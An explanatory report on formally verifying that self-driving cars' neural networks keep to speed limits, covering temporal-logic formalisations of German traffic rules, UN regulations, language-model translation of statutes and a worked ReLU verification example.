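# Can it be proved that a self-driving car's neural networks will obey the speed limit?

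## What is being asked, and which parts of the car it concerns

A self-driving car is a car whose software can steer, accelerate and brake for long stretches with no person at the controls, or with a person who only supervises. Much of this software now consists of neural networks. A neural network is a large mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a camera image, and outputs other numbers, such as a steering angle or an acceleration. It contains thousands to billions of weights, which set how strongly each number influences the next. A training program adjusts the weights over many examples until the outputs come close to the desired ones, so engineers do not write them by hand. Any part of the driving software that gets its behaviour from such training is called a learned component.

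Traffic law sets a maximum speed for almost every road. To check that a car with hand-written software respects the limit, an engineer could look for the line of code that compares the car's speed with it. A trained network has only weights, so there is no such line to find. Formal verification, a branch of computer science, instead uses mathematical proof to check that a system has a stated property. Whether such a proof can cover a car driven by neural networks depends on which part of the car the proof is about and exactly what it must show.

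### One speed decision, from sensor to wheel

A self-driving car travelling at 80 km/h on a country road has to slow down as it approaches a village where the limit drops to 50. In the older, modular design, separate programs do different parts of this job. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five parts: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

Cameras record the road ahead, radar and laser scanners measure distances, and satellite positioning and wheel sensors provide the car's position and speed. Software then matches these readings against a stored map to find the car's exact position. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats this step as a separate layer. Next, the software estimates the speed limit. A network trained on pictures of road signs classifies the sign at the village entrance as a "50", and the map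 may also list a limit for that stretch of road. Tesla's system, for example, uses both cameras and map data, according to TimesLIVE's *Sweden may oppose Tesla’s supervised self-driving tech in Europe over speeding concerns* (2026). The two sources can disagree, so the software needs a rule for settling on one number, called the system-determined limit.

After other software has forecast what nearby vehicles will do, the planner computes a trajectory, which is a list of future positions with a time attached to each. The trajectory therefore sets the car's speed as well as its path. The speed limit can be imposed here as a constraint, so that the planner considers only trajectories whose speeds stay below it. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, a survey by Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), describes this approach. Slowing from 80 to 50 km/h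 at a gentle 2 metres per second squared takes about four seconds and 75 metres, so the plan has to include braking well before the sign. Finally, a speed controller compares the planned speed with the measured speed many times a second and commands the motor or the brakes to correct any difference. The car's response depends on its weight, the slope, the tyres and the delay before the brakes take effect.

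In a modular car, the learned components sit mostly near the front of this chain. Sign reading and object detection nearly always use neural networks, and forecasting often does. The planner may or may not use them, and the speed controller is usually a short hand-written formula. Separating the components makes faults easier to trace but doesn't stop them from spreading. Kapse gives the example of a misclassified traffic light that leads to a wrong path and possibly a collision. A "50" misread as an "80" would pass down the chain in the same way, even if the planner and the controller both worked correctly.

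The newer design is the end-to-end driving network, one large network that turns camera and other sensor data directly into a planned path or control commands. Tesla moved to it in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, which replaced thousands of lines of hand-written rules with a single network, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* reports that Tesla's AI chief, Ashok Elluswamy, said the modular version was much easier to debug, but that "codifying human values was really difficult". The term "end-to-end" also covers many current systems that keep recognisable internal stages, such as a bird's-eye map of the scene, as Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. These systems count as end-to-end because all their stages are trained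 together, towards the final driving behaviour.

Nvidia's Alpamayo gives an idea of what a proof would have to deal with. It is a vision-language-action model (VLA), meaning that it links camera images, text and driving commands. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) lists its inputs as images from several cameras, the car's own recent motion and a text prompt. The motion history consists of 16 positions over 1.6 seconds, according to *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026). The network first generates a short text that links its driving decision to causes in the scene, and then a series of acceleration and curvature values, which further software converts into a trajectory. The speed limit is not a separate input. Unless someone writes it into the prompt, it can affect the output only through the pixels of a sign. The raw outputs don't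 include a speed either. An acceleration of 1 metre per second squared is fine at 40 km/h in our village and illegal at 50, so we can't tell whether the network commanded too much without knowing the car's current speed.

If such a network keeps to the limit, it does so because of its training. In *Towards Lawful Autonomous Driving*, Jian, Yu and colleagues (2026) say they think automated cars break traffic laws mainly because most driving models learn behaviour implicitly from data, with no step that encodes the law. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a first training phase in which the network copies human drivers, including their biases, and a second in which rewards push it towards safer behaviour. Human drivers speed, so the first phase presumably teaches some speeding. The second can reward obeying the law, which makes speeding rarer but doesn't rule it out.

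### What a formal guarantee consists of

A formal guarantee is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds in every case covered by stated assumptions. The property, called the specification, is written precisely enough for a machine to check. The proof applies to a model, which is a mathematical description of the network alone or of the network together with the car's motion and the road. It must show that every behavior the model allows satisfies the specification.

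In a toy case, the specification is that the speed *v* never exceeds 50 km/h. In the model, a controller picks an acceleration *a* (in km/h per second) ten times a second, and over each tenth of a second the speed changes steadily from *v* to *v* + 0.1*a*. Suppose the controller never picks an *a* greater than (50 − *v*)/0.1. Then the new speed is at most *v* + (50 − *v*), which is 50. A car that starts at or below 50 is therefore still at or below 50 after one step and, by the same reasoning, after every later step.

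Those few lines cover every starting speed and every length of journey, but only if the real car matches the model. If it rolls downhill and gains more speed than 0.1*a*, the car still speeds even though the proof is correct. Manas and colleagues attach the same condition to proofs about traffic rules, which hold only if the car's model follows the formalised rules and the assumptions are true. If a neural network replaces the toy controller, the hard part is proving the sentence that begins with "suppose" for a function with perhaps millions of weights.

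A tester, by contrast, runs the car in a finite number of situations and observes what it does. Testing on a real road has one clear advantage over proof because it doesn't rely on a model that could be wrong, though testing in a simulator does. Its weakness is that it doesn't cover the situations between those tried. Neural networks sometimes react in unexpected and incorrect ways to even slight changes in their inputs, so a network that behaves well on one image of a road might behave badly on a nearly identical one. Tran and Xiang (2020) argue in *Verification Approaches for Learning-Enabled Autonomous Cyber–Physical Systems* that safety-critical uses therefore need methods beyond testing.

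"Never exceed the limit" is what computer scientists call a safety property, meaning a claim that some bad event never happens, whether or not that event could injure anyone. A car that drives for an hour at 49 km/h and for one second at 51 has violated a 50 km/h limit, and nothing it does later can change that. "The car eventually reaches its destination" is a different kind of property. No finite recording of the drive can refute it, because the car could still arrive later. To state both kinds of property exactly, researchers often use temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold always, eventually or within a set time.

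A single violation breaks the rule, so a proof must show that the car or the network can never reach a forbidden state, not just that it behaves well on average. Tran and Xiang illustrate this for a single network by computing the set of all outputs that a given set of inputs can produce and checking that it does not overlap with the forbidden set. Finding the exact set often takes too much computation, so many methods compute a set that is somewhat too large. If this larger set does not overlap with the forbidden set, the property holds. If it does, a violation is possible, but the overlap may exist only because the set was enlarged.

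A parked car obeys the speed limit, and so does a car that crawls along a motorway at 10 km/h. A proof that a car will obey the limit therefore doesn't show that it will drive well, or even that it will move. Engineers have to ensure those things separately.

### Three questions that sound like one

"Will the car's neural networks obey the speed limit?" runs together three questions with different answers.

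The narrowest question is whether the network commands a legal speed. It concerns only the network's outputs, or the speeds that follow directly from them. If a learned planner outputs 58 km/h for the village street, the answer is no, even if the brakes then keep the car within the limit.

Another question is whether the car itself travels at a legal speed. Suppose the network commands 50 km/h exactly at the village sign, while the car is still doing 80. The command is legal, but with gentle braking the car is speeding for the next 75 metres. A steep hill or slow brakes can also keep the car above the commanded speed. Tran and Xiang divide verification research in the same way, into work on the correctness of the learned component alone and work on the whole system, in which the component interacts with the physics of the vehicle.

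Neither kind of work establishes whether the limit the car uses is the legal one. This report calls the legal limit for a given vehicle, place and time the "applicable limit". Suppose that roadworks in the village have lowered it to 30 km/h and that a lorry hides the temporary sign. The software still uses 50, so the network commands 50 and the car drives 20 km/h over the limit, even though every component downstream of the sign reader behaves as designed. Jian and colleagues note that posted limits differ even between cities in one country and that revised rules take effect on particular dates, so a limit that was correct last month may no longer apply.

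The three fit together as a chain of inequalities:

speed of the car ≤ commanded speed ≤ system-determined limit ≤ applicable limit

If every link in the chain holds at every moment, the car obeys the speed limit. It could still obey the limit if a link failed, because a device between the network and the brakes could block an excessive command before it takes effect. But proving one link does not prove the others, and a headline such as "network proved to obey speed limit" could refer to a proof of any one link.

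The UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) writes vehicle rules that many countries apply. Its *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance, already distinguishes four quantities: the permitted limit, the system-determined limit, the "current maximum speed" and the actual vehicle speed. The current maximum comes either from the driver's own setting or from the system-determined limit. The regulation is stricter about staying within the current maximum than about determining the permitted limit. The system "shall" keep the vehicle's speed from exceeding the current maximum, which means it must always do so, though the manufacturer may declare reasonable technical tolerances, for instance for an inaccurate speedometer. But the system only "shall aim to" determine the permitted limit, a phrase used for requirements that may not always be achievable.

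### Who is driving, and three ways to answer

The importance of a guarantee also depends on who is responsible for the car. With driver assistance, a human remains responsible and must supervise throughout, even when the software does all the steering and braking. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public handout, explains that you are driving when support features are on, even if your feet are off the pedals, but not when automated features are on. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) places automated driving systems, which perform the complete driving task, at Levels 3 to 5 on the industry's scale from Level 0 to Level 5. UNECE places the systems under Regulation 171 at Level 2.

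Both kinds are now common. Jian and colleagues report that more than half of new cars sold have Level 2 systems, and that Waymo, whose robotaxis carry passengers with no driver, completed over 14 million trips in 2025. A system's legal category can also understate what its software does. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can handle most of a city trip but still counts as driver assistance, including in Europe. According to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026), a vote on its approval there may take place on 15 December. Afonso (2026), in *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50%*, reports that Tesla is reducing the margin by which the system may exceed the speed limit there.

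For driver assistance, Regulation 171 allows for the possibility that systems may not fully comply with traffic rules across many countries, and relies on the driver to stay involved and compensate. The driver can also exceed the limit by pressing the accelerator, which overrides the system, so any guarantee about the software covers only the time when the software controls the speed. In a robotaxi, the software controls the speed for the whole trip and there is no driver to notice a missed sign, so the case for some kind of assurance is much stronger.

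There are three main proposals for where that assurance should come from. One is to prove mathematically that no input in a stated range leads the network to command a speed above the limit. Another is to enforce the limit outside the network with a runtime guard, a simple checked program that inspects each command while the car is driving and replaces unsafe ones. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes something related, a separate onboard layer that verifies the trajectories generated by the company's driving model. But Waymo (2026) describes that layer as AI-based too, which makes it harder to prove anything about than a simple program.

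The remaining proposal is to accept a long enough record of lawful driving in place of a proof. Waymo had driven 200 million driverless miles by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global rules for automated driving systems, which also lean toward this approach. Manufacturers must demonstrate compliance with traffic rules through simulation, track tests and real-world trials, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

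## How a speed limit is written as a precise rule

A proof, a runtime guard and a review of driving records all depend on a definition of speeding that a program can apply. The obvious candidate for the village street is "the speed is always at most 50 km/h". In temporal logic this becomes

G (*v* ≤ 50)

where *v* is the car's speed in km/h and G, short for "globally", means "at every moment from now on".

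A program checks the formula by sampling the speed, say ten times a second, and recording whether *v* ≤ 50 is true for each sample. Logicians call the resulting list of trues and falses a trace, and the formula holds if the trace contains no false. *Efficiently Ensuring Traffic Rule Compliance of Motion Plans by Incorporating Scenario Knowledge* (Lercher, Reisenberg and Althoff, 2025) defines other common operators over traces in the same way. "Finally" (F) requires a statement to be true at least once. "Until" (U) requires one statement to stay true until another becomes true. Linear temporal logic combines such operators with "and", "or" and "not". Metric temporal logic adds time windows, so F[0,3] means "at some point within the next three seconds".

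Manas and colleagues explain that another variant, signal temporal logic, can also express how far a car is from breaking a rule. For the village street, that number is the smallest value of 50 − *v* during the drive. A car that peaks at 47 km/h scores 3, and one that peaks at 51 km/h scores −1.

The formula is exact, but it uses a fixed limit of 50. On a real road, the right number depends on the lane, the type of vehicle, how far ahead the car can see and the limit on the next sign.

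### Four limits in place of one

Maierhofer, Rettinger and colleagues (2020), in *Formalization of Interstate Traffic Rules in Temporal Logic*, worked out a fuller rule for German motorways. They extracted it from the German Road Traffic Regulation (StVO), court decisions, advice from lawyers and the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, a treaty on which many countries base their traffic law. They then restated the rule in exact but ordinary language so that lawyers could check it. Finally, they defined its terms mathematically and combined them into a formula.

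Their speed rule, R_G3, draws on several provisions of the StVO and on traffic sign 274, which sets a maximum speed. In words and symbols, it is

G (keeps lane limit ∧ keeps field-of-view limit ∧ keeps vehicle-type limit ∧ keeps braking limit)

where ∧ means "and". Each of the four parts is a predicate, a statement about the car at one moment that a program can evaluate as true or false.

The lane limit covers what most people mean by the speed limit. Maierhofer and colleagues divide the road into short pieces of lane called lanelets, each with its own limit. The car must obey the lowest limit among all the lanelets that any part of its body touches:

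*v* ≤ *v*_lane, where *v*_lane = min {limit(*l*) : the car occupies lanelet *l*}

A car moving from a lane with a limit of 120 km/h into one with a limit of 100 km/h must therefore have slowed to 100 by the time its first corner crosses the line. If a new lanelet begins at each sign, a lower limit applies once the front bumper reaches the sign, and a higher one only once the rear bumper has passed it.

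The field-of-view limit, *v*_fov, is the highest speed from which the car can stop within the distance it can see, which the researchers set at 200 metres. They pessimistically assume that the car is accelerating as hard as it can when it has to start braking. A car travelling at *v* metres per second and braking at *b* metres per second squared needs *v*²/(2*b*) metres to stop. At 180 km/h and the paper's maximum braking of 10 m/s², this is 125 metres, which leaves 75 metres to allow for the initial acceleration. If rain cuts the available braking to 5 m/s², the stopping distance doubles to 250 metres, which is farther than the car can see. The limit would then fall to about 160 km/h, even without allowing for the initial acceleration.

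The program looks up the vehicle-type limit, *v*_type, which is the maximum speed for that kind of vehicle. For trucks, it is 22.22 m/s, or 80 km/h.

The braking limit, *v*_br, deals with the next sign. It is the highest speed from which the car can still get down to an upcoming lower limit without braking abruptly. "Abruptly" means decelerating by more than 2 m/s², or increasing the deceleration by more than 2 m/s² within a second. Leaving aside this second condition and the pessimistic start, a car at distance *d* from the sign can travel at

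*v*_br = √(*v*_next² + 2 · 2 · *d*)

where *v*_next is the coming limit and the speeds are again in metres per second. For the village sign, this gives 80 km/h at 75 metres, which matches the braking distance in the previous section.

This last predicate catches a mistake that the naive formula detects too late. A car doing 80 km/h ten metres before the village is still legal under the posted limits, but no reasonable braking will bring it down to 50 in time. If the car holds 80 all the way, G (*v* ≤ limit) turns false only at the sign, while R_G3 turns false about 75 metres before it, when the driver or the software can still brake in time. But R_G3 can be stricter than the law. A driver who brakes at 4 m/s² and passes the sign at exactly 50 has broken R_G3, though presumably not the posted limit. The 2 m/s² threshold is a parameter the researchers chose.

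Since all four predicates are upper bounds on the same speed, the whole rule shortens to

G (*v* ≤ min(*v*_lane, *v*_fov, *v*_type, *v*_br))

The naive formula therefore has the right form, and the hard part is computing its right-hand side. That form helps with proofs, because "always below a bound" is about the simplest kind of statement to prove. Other traffic rules need much longer formulas. A right-of-way rule, for example, has to distinguish many cases. Lercher and colleagues removed the parts of such formulas that could not matter in the scene at hand before planning a path, which made planning between 5.8 and 68 times faster in their experiments, depending on the planner.

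### How human drivers score

Maierhofer and colleagues tested their rules on more than 2,500 vehicles, mostly from highD, a collection of drone recordings of traffic on German motorways. Of these vehicles, 77.92% satisfied R_G3, 62.92% kept a safe distance from the vehicle ahead, and 36.56% obeyed all the tested rules.

The recordings cover only several seconds per vehicle, yet more than a fifth of drivers broke the speed rule in that time. The share would probably be higher over a whole journey. The test also simplified two of the four limits. The parameter list sets both the field-of-view limit and the braking limit at a flat 50 m/s (180 km/h), so most of the violations presumably involved posted limits and the truck limit. The predicates allow no margin, so a driver at 120.1 km/h in a 120 km/h zone counts as a violator just as one at 150 km/h does.

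Running a formula on real traffic data can also reveal errors in the formula. In *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability*, Esterle, Gressenbuch and Knoll (2020) wrote rules for German dual carriageways in linear temporal logic. They found errors in their predicates when they tested the rules on a public dataset.

### The rule against driving too slowly

A parked car satisfies R_G3 perfectly. German law closes this loophole in § 3(2) of the StVO, which forbids drivers to impede traffic by going too slowly without good reason. Maierhofer and colleagues turn it into rule R_G4:

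G (¬ slow vehicle ahead ⇒ preserves flow)

Here ¬ means "not" and ⇒ means "if … then". A car preserves the flow if it drives less than 15 m/s, or 54 km/h, below the speed it could legally reach. That speed is the minimum of the same four limits as in R_G3, except that a suggested speed of about 132 km/h replaces the posted limit on sections without one. In a 120 km/h zone with a clear view and no lower limit ahead, a car with an open lane must therefore drive faster than 66 km/h and no faster than 120 km/h. Of the recorded vehicles, 99.79% satisfied R_G4, which is unsurprising with such a wide margin.

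Because R_G4 measures slowness against the car's own legal maximum, at any moment some speed satisfies both rules, but a moving car can't always reach that speed in time. Suppose a car leaves roadworks with a 60 km/h limit and enters an empty section with no limit. The reference speed jumps from 60 to 132, so R_G4 now requires more than 78 km/h, but the car is still doing 60, the most R_G3 allowed in the roadworks. At a normal acceleration of 2 m/s², it violates R_G4 for about two and a half seconds. Since both rules begin with "always", no car can satisfy both of them on this road. R_G4 needs to allow a few seconds for acceleration, because any attempt to prove both rules as written would fail however well the car drove.

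A different reading of § 3(2) leads to a worse conflict. Esterle and colleagues report that Decastro and colleagues defined impeding traffic by comparing the car's speed with the average speed of the vehicles around it. If those vehicles average 140 km/h in a 120 km/h zone and the permitted gap is 15 km/h, the car has to exceed 125 km/h and break the limit. Both definitions are reasonable translations of the same sentence, but only this one can require a car to speed. Ranking one duty above another can settle such conflicts, but someone has to choose the ranking.

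UN negotiators have run into the same problem with a rule written in words rather than numbers. In April 2026 the UK proposed new guidance on the paragraph about unreasonable disruption of traffic in the draft UN regulation on automated driving systems, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026). The guidance clarifies that a car may use an on-ramp, slow for traffic lights or wait to turn, even though others then have to adjust their speed.

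### Parts of the law that resist a formula

Researchers were translating law into logic well before self-driving cars, and the British Nationality Act is a well-known early example. In *Formalising and Monitoring Traffic Rules for Autonomous Vehicles in Isabelle/HOL*, Rizaldi, Keinholz and colleagues (2017) first wrote traffic rules abstractly, leaving terms such as "safe distance" undefined. They then gave each term a concrete meaning, using the theorem prover Isabelle to verify this second step. Esterle and colleagues adopted the same two steps. Separating them is useful for speed rules because the abstract rule is nearly always easy to write, while its terms are harder to define.

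Under § 3(1) of the StVO, drivers may go only as fast as lets them keep constant control of the vehicle, even if the signs allow more. Esterle and colleagues treat this as a question of tyre grip and leave it to the car's control software, which limits acceleration. They exclude limited visibility from their rules. Maierhofer and colleagues instead account for weather through the field-of-view limit and the safe distance, so a car in fog could break their speed rule while meeting Esterle's. Both approaches still require knowing how slippery the road is.

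Such gaps were common in a larger project. Westhofen, Stierand and colleagues worked with a carmaker and a law firm and found over 160 StVO rules relevant to motorway driving (in Borges, Satoh and Schweighofer's *Proceedings of the International Workshop on Methodologies for Translating Legal Norms*, 2022). They formalised 111 of these rules, using more than 600 terms, but could complete only 62% of the 111. The rest depended on terms that they could define only partly or not at all. The shortest stopping distance is one such term, because it varies with road surface, tyres, weather and temperature.

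**Limits with conditions.** Some limits apply only at night, only in the wet or only when children are present. Esterle and colleagues write their rules in an if-then form and put exceptions into the "if" part, which also suits these limits. A school street with a limit of 50, or 30 when children are present, becomes

G ((children present ⇒ *v* ≤ 30) ∧ *v* ≤ 50)

A clock is enough to check whether it is night, but checking whether children are present is much harder. "Children present" might include a child on the far pavement, a teenager on a bicycle or a class behind a school fence, and someone must decide which cases count before the formula can work. Westhofen and colleagues call this the congruence problem. The lawyer's concept and the software's must cover the same cases, although requirement writers, programmers and testers all handle the concept in between. In their example, a lawyer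 counts rail vehicles as vehicles, but an engineer has trained the detector only on vehicles with wheels. They also ask how a developer can justify assuming that the car's sensors will detect the relevant object at all.

**Temporary and variable signs.** In R_G3 a limit belongs to a piece of road and doesn't change with time. To cover roadworks or electronic signs over a motorway, the function limit(*l*) has to become limit(*l*, *t*), where *t* is the time. But suppose an electronic sign drops from 120 to 80 km/h just as a car travelling at 120 km/h reaches it. Braking to the new limit at 2 m/s² takes about 5.6 seconds and 154 metres, and the car breaks the rule for all that time, although its driver couldn't have known the limit would drop.

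Metric temporal logic can express a period of grace. Maierhofer and colleagues use one in their safe-distance rule, which gives a car three seconds to restore its distance after another vehicle cuts in. The same device for a variable sign would be

G (¬ O[0,6] (limit dropped) ⇒ *v* ≤ limit)

where O[0,6] means "at some point in the last six seconds". As written, the formula permits any speed at all during the grace period, so a usable version would also require the car to brake steadily. It also assumes that the law grants such a period, which is a question for lawyers.

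Some stretches of German motorway have no general speed limit for cars. Maierhofer and colleagues set the limit there to infinity, so every speed satisfies the lane predicate and only the other three limits restrict the car. This makes *v*_fov, which depends on the car's assumed braking power, much more important for a proof. An error in that assumption may never matter on a road with a 100 km/h limit, but on an unlimited road the assumption determines the highest permitted speed.

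R_G3 compares the car's speed with the limit exactly, but no instrument measures speed exactly. Westhofen and colleagues handle vague terms by writing many rules twice, once to identify cases that certainly comply and once to identify cases that certainly violate the rule, and the same method works here. If a speedometer may be wrong by up to 2 km/h either way, a reading of 48 or less certainly complies with a limit of 50, and a reading above 52 certainly violates it. A reading between these could be either, and Lercher and colleagues have used a third truth value, "unknown", for such cases. A proof of compliance should use the stricter version and show that the reading never exceeds 48. A fine would presumably require a reading above 52.

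### What UN rules require of automated cars

The legal duty is much shorter than any of these formulas. Under paragraph 5.1.2 of UN Regulation 157, quoted by Westhofen and colleagues, an automated lane-keeping system that is switched on "shall comply with traffic rules relating to the dynamic driving task" wherever the car is driving. The "dynamic driving task" is the moment-to-moment work of driving, which includes choosing a speed. The rule relies on each country's traffic law, including its vagueness, and sets no number or tolerance of its own. Its "shall" is also firmer than the wording of Regulation 171, under which driver assistance systems "shall aim to" determine the limit.

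A broader regulation, the UN's global rules for automated driving systems, is coming. The rules went to a vote on 24 June 2026, according to The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that there were two votes on identical rules, one under a 1958 agreement whose members accept each other's vehicle approvals, and the other under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, Canada and China but has no mutual recognition.

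The version of the rules under the 1958 agreement is legally still a draft, provisionally numbered 185, although press reports called the rules adopted. A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object. If no more than one-fifth object, the regulation counts as adopted and enters into force at the end of January 2027.

The new rules resemble Regulation 157 on traffic law. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must comply with traffic laws, and the manufacturer must show that the system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the draft for the 1998 agreement, notes that the draft sets no quantitative performance requirements and prescribes no particular technology.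 The draft therefore neither requires nor rules out a mathematical proof.

The manufacturer instead submits a safety case, a structured argument with evidence for each claim. According to a co-chair of the drafting group, cited in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the rules rely more on safety cases, audited company processes and monitoring cars in service than on tests with a pass mark. A formal guarantee could serve as evidence in a safety case, but the manufacturer would first have to persuade the authority that the formula matches the law. GlobalAutoRegs reports that China has presented a more detailed approach, a test method for compliance with traffic rules that has 398 evaluation criteria and combines simulation, closed tracks and public roads.

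### Letting language models do the translation

Writing these rules by hand is slow, and traffic laws differ between countries and change over time. Several groups have therefore used large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to translate the statutes. The review *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement* (2025) describes an early system, TR2MTL, which used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, with a human expert involved, to turn rules from the StVO and the Vienna Convention into metric temporal logic.

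Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, tried to translate traffic rules without the expert. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 twenty rules that German courts had derived from the StVO and asked for code in Prolog, a programming language based on logic. The model first identified who must do what and under which conditions, then described the road scene implicit in the rule, mapped everything to logical terms, and wrote the code with a short explanation. People then judged whether each translation ran and was faithful to the rule.

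The four-stage method translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. When the model was given nineteen worked examples and translated directly, it got 12 right. It got 11 right when the researchers had first rewritten the rules in simpler, more regular English. With only twenty rules, a gap of three or four is weak evidence that one method is better. All twenty rules concern solid white lines, so the scores don't show how well the model would translate a speed rule.

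In one error, the direct translation put "and" where the rule meant "or". Writing "or" for "and" in R_G3 would let a car obey any one of its four limits and ignore the rest. The model left out the causal link in a rule that forbids overtaking because the lane is too narrow. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a fixed prohibition, partly because Prolog has no built-in operators for time. Vague phrases became equally vague code, such as a "safe distance" term that didn't specify a distance. The model often captured exceptions within a rule but didn't consistently establish which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

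Jian and colleagues used the small open model Qwen3-8B on a larger body of law, 310 provisions from Chinese traffic laws and a national standard. Their system writes requirements in plain text, not as logical formulas. It describes each traffic scene with tags from a list of 227, such as "T-intersection", and retrieves a provision only if the scene has every tag that the provision requires. Without this step, a model asked about roadworks searches by surface keywords, so it may retrieve the general speed limit and miss the special, lower one.

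The researchers compared the resulting requirements with ones that people had written for 896 combinations of tags. On a measure of shared words that runs from 0 to 1, the system scored 0.73 for things a car must do and 0.77 for things it must not do. The same model without help scored 0.23 and 0.15. But this measure is unsuitable for speed limits, because a requirement with the wrong limit can still score highly. If the correct requirement is "Do not exceed 30 km/h in the work zone", then "Do not exceed 50 km/h in the work zone" would score 0.89, because eight of its nine words match.

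Stronger models than GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-8B were available by late 2026, and they would probably make fewer of these mistakes. Their translations would still need checking, because a verification program checks the car only against the formula it receives. If the translation puts 50 where the law has 30, the proof can succeed even though the car breaks the speed limit. Zin and colleagues want human experts to validate the result, and Maierhofer and colleagues' method includes a plain-language step that a lawyer can check without knowing temporal logic.

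## Proving that a network never commands more than the limit

Once the speed rule is written as a single inequality, the most direct way to guarantee it is to prove that no input can make the network command a speed above the limit. Researchers call this neural network verification.

The main argument for this approach is that a proof covers the inputs that testing misses. Training also covers only some inputs: Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) point out in *Reluplex* that engineers train a network on a finite set of examples and expect it to behave correctly on all others.

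In *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025) trained a network to brake, hold its speed or accelerate behind another car in simulated highway driving. They then used a verifier called NCubeV to search for all the states in which the network's choice was unsafe. The search took 3.6 hours and showed that the network was unsafe. The researchers counted 538 crashes in the simulator's default environment, including one that braking could have avoided. Their rule was about collisions, but the same kind of search works for speed limits.

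They also argue that a network verified in advance can drive without a monitor, which helps when there is no obvious safe action for a monitor to substitute. This argument is weaker for speed limits, because a monitor can replace an excessive command with the limit. The main reason to verify the network is therefore to find faults before the car is on the road.

### A network small enough to check by hand

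In general form, the statement to be proved, called the query, is

for all *x* in *X*: *F*(*x*) is in *A*

where *F* is the network, *X* the set of inputs and *A* the set of allowed outputs. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) uses this form for vehicle controllers. For a speed limit it becomes

for all *x* in *X*: *u* ≤ *L*

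where *u* is the speed that the network commands and *L* is the limit it receives as an input.

A tiny network is enough to show how a proof works. Its inputs are the limit *L*, between 8 and 14 metres per second (about 29 to 50 km/h), and the gap *g* to the car in front, between 0 and 50 metres. Its output is

*u* = ReLU(*L*) − ReLU(*L* − 0.5*g*)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Many real networks consist largely of weighted sums and ReLUs. This network commands either the limit or the speed at which the car would cover the gap in two seconds, whichever is slower. With a limit of 14 and a gap of 40 metres, *L* − 0.5*g* is −6, so the second ReLU gives 0 and the command is 14. With a gap of 20 metres, the second ReLU gives 4 and the command is 10.

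The simplest check is to work out the smallest and largest value at each step. ReLU(*L*) lies between 8 and 14. *L* − 0.5*g* lies between −17 and 14, so its ReLU lies between 0 and 14. The command *u* is therefore at most 14 − 0 = 14. Since *L* is at least 8, *u* − *L* is at most 14 − 8 = 6. This bound is correct, but it doesn't prove that the network obeys the limit, because it doesn't rule out a command 6 m/s above it.

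The bound is loose because it pairs a command of 14, which is possible only when the limit is 14, with a limit of 8. Cutting the range of *L* into six pieces, each 1 m/s wide, lowers the bound from 6 to 1. But no number of pieces brings it to 0, because the network often commands exactly the limit, with no margin. If the network always stayed at least 0.5 m/s below the limit, twelve pieces would be enough.

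It works better to keep *L* as a symbol. *L* is always positive, so ReLU(*L*) is just *L*, and

*u* − *L* = *L* − ReLU(*L* − 0.5*g*) − *L* = −ReLU(*L* − 0.5*g*) ≤ 0

A ReLU's output is never negative, so the command never exceeds the limit. This argument covers all of the infinitely many combinations of limit and gap in *X*.

Suppose training had produced a slightly different weight, so that the first term is ReLU(1.02*L*). The proof then fails, and a verifier can return a counterexample, such as *L* = 14 and *g* = 50, where the command is 14.28 m/s, about 1 km/h too fast. An engineer can feed these two numbers into the network and see the violation.

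Random testing would find this fault quickly, because more than half the inputs in *X* trigger it, but rarer faults are harder to find this way. Suppose the original network had a third hidden neuron that adds 10 · ReLU(*g* − 49.9) to the output. The command would be up to 1 m/s too high, but only for gaps between 49.9 and 50 metres, which is 0.2% of the range. A hundred tests at random gaps would miss the fault about 82% of the time. A correct verifier would never report this network as proved.

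### Splitting the network into cases

Each ReLU is either active, passing a positive input on unchanged, or inactive, turning a negative input into 0. Once we fix which ReLUs are active, the whole network is a linear formula, and standard, fast algorithms can check a linear inequality.

In the example, the first ReLU is always active, which leaves two cases. If *L* − 0.5*g* ≥ 0, the command is 0.5*g*, which is at most *L*. If *L* − 0.5*g* < 0, the command is *L*. Both cases obey the rule. With the faulty weight of 1.02, the command in the second case is 1.02*L*, which breaks the rule.

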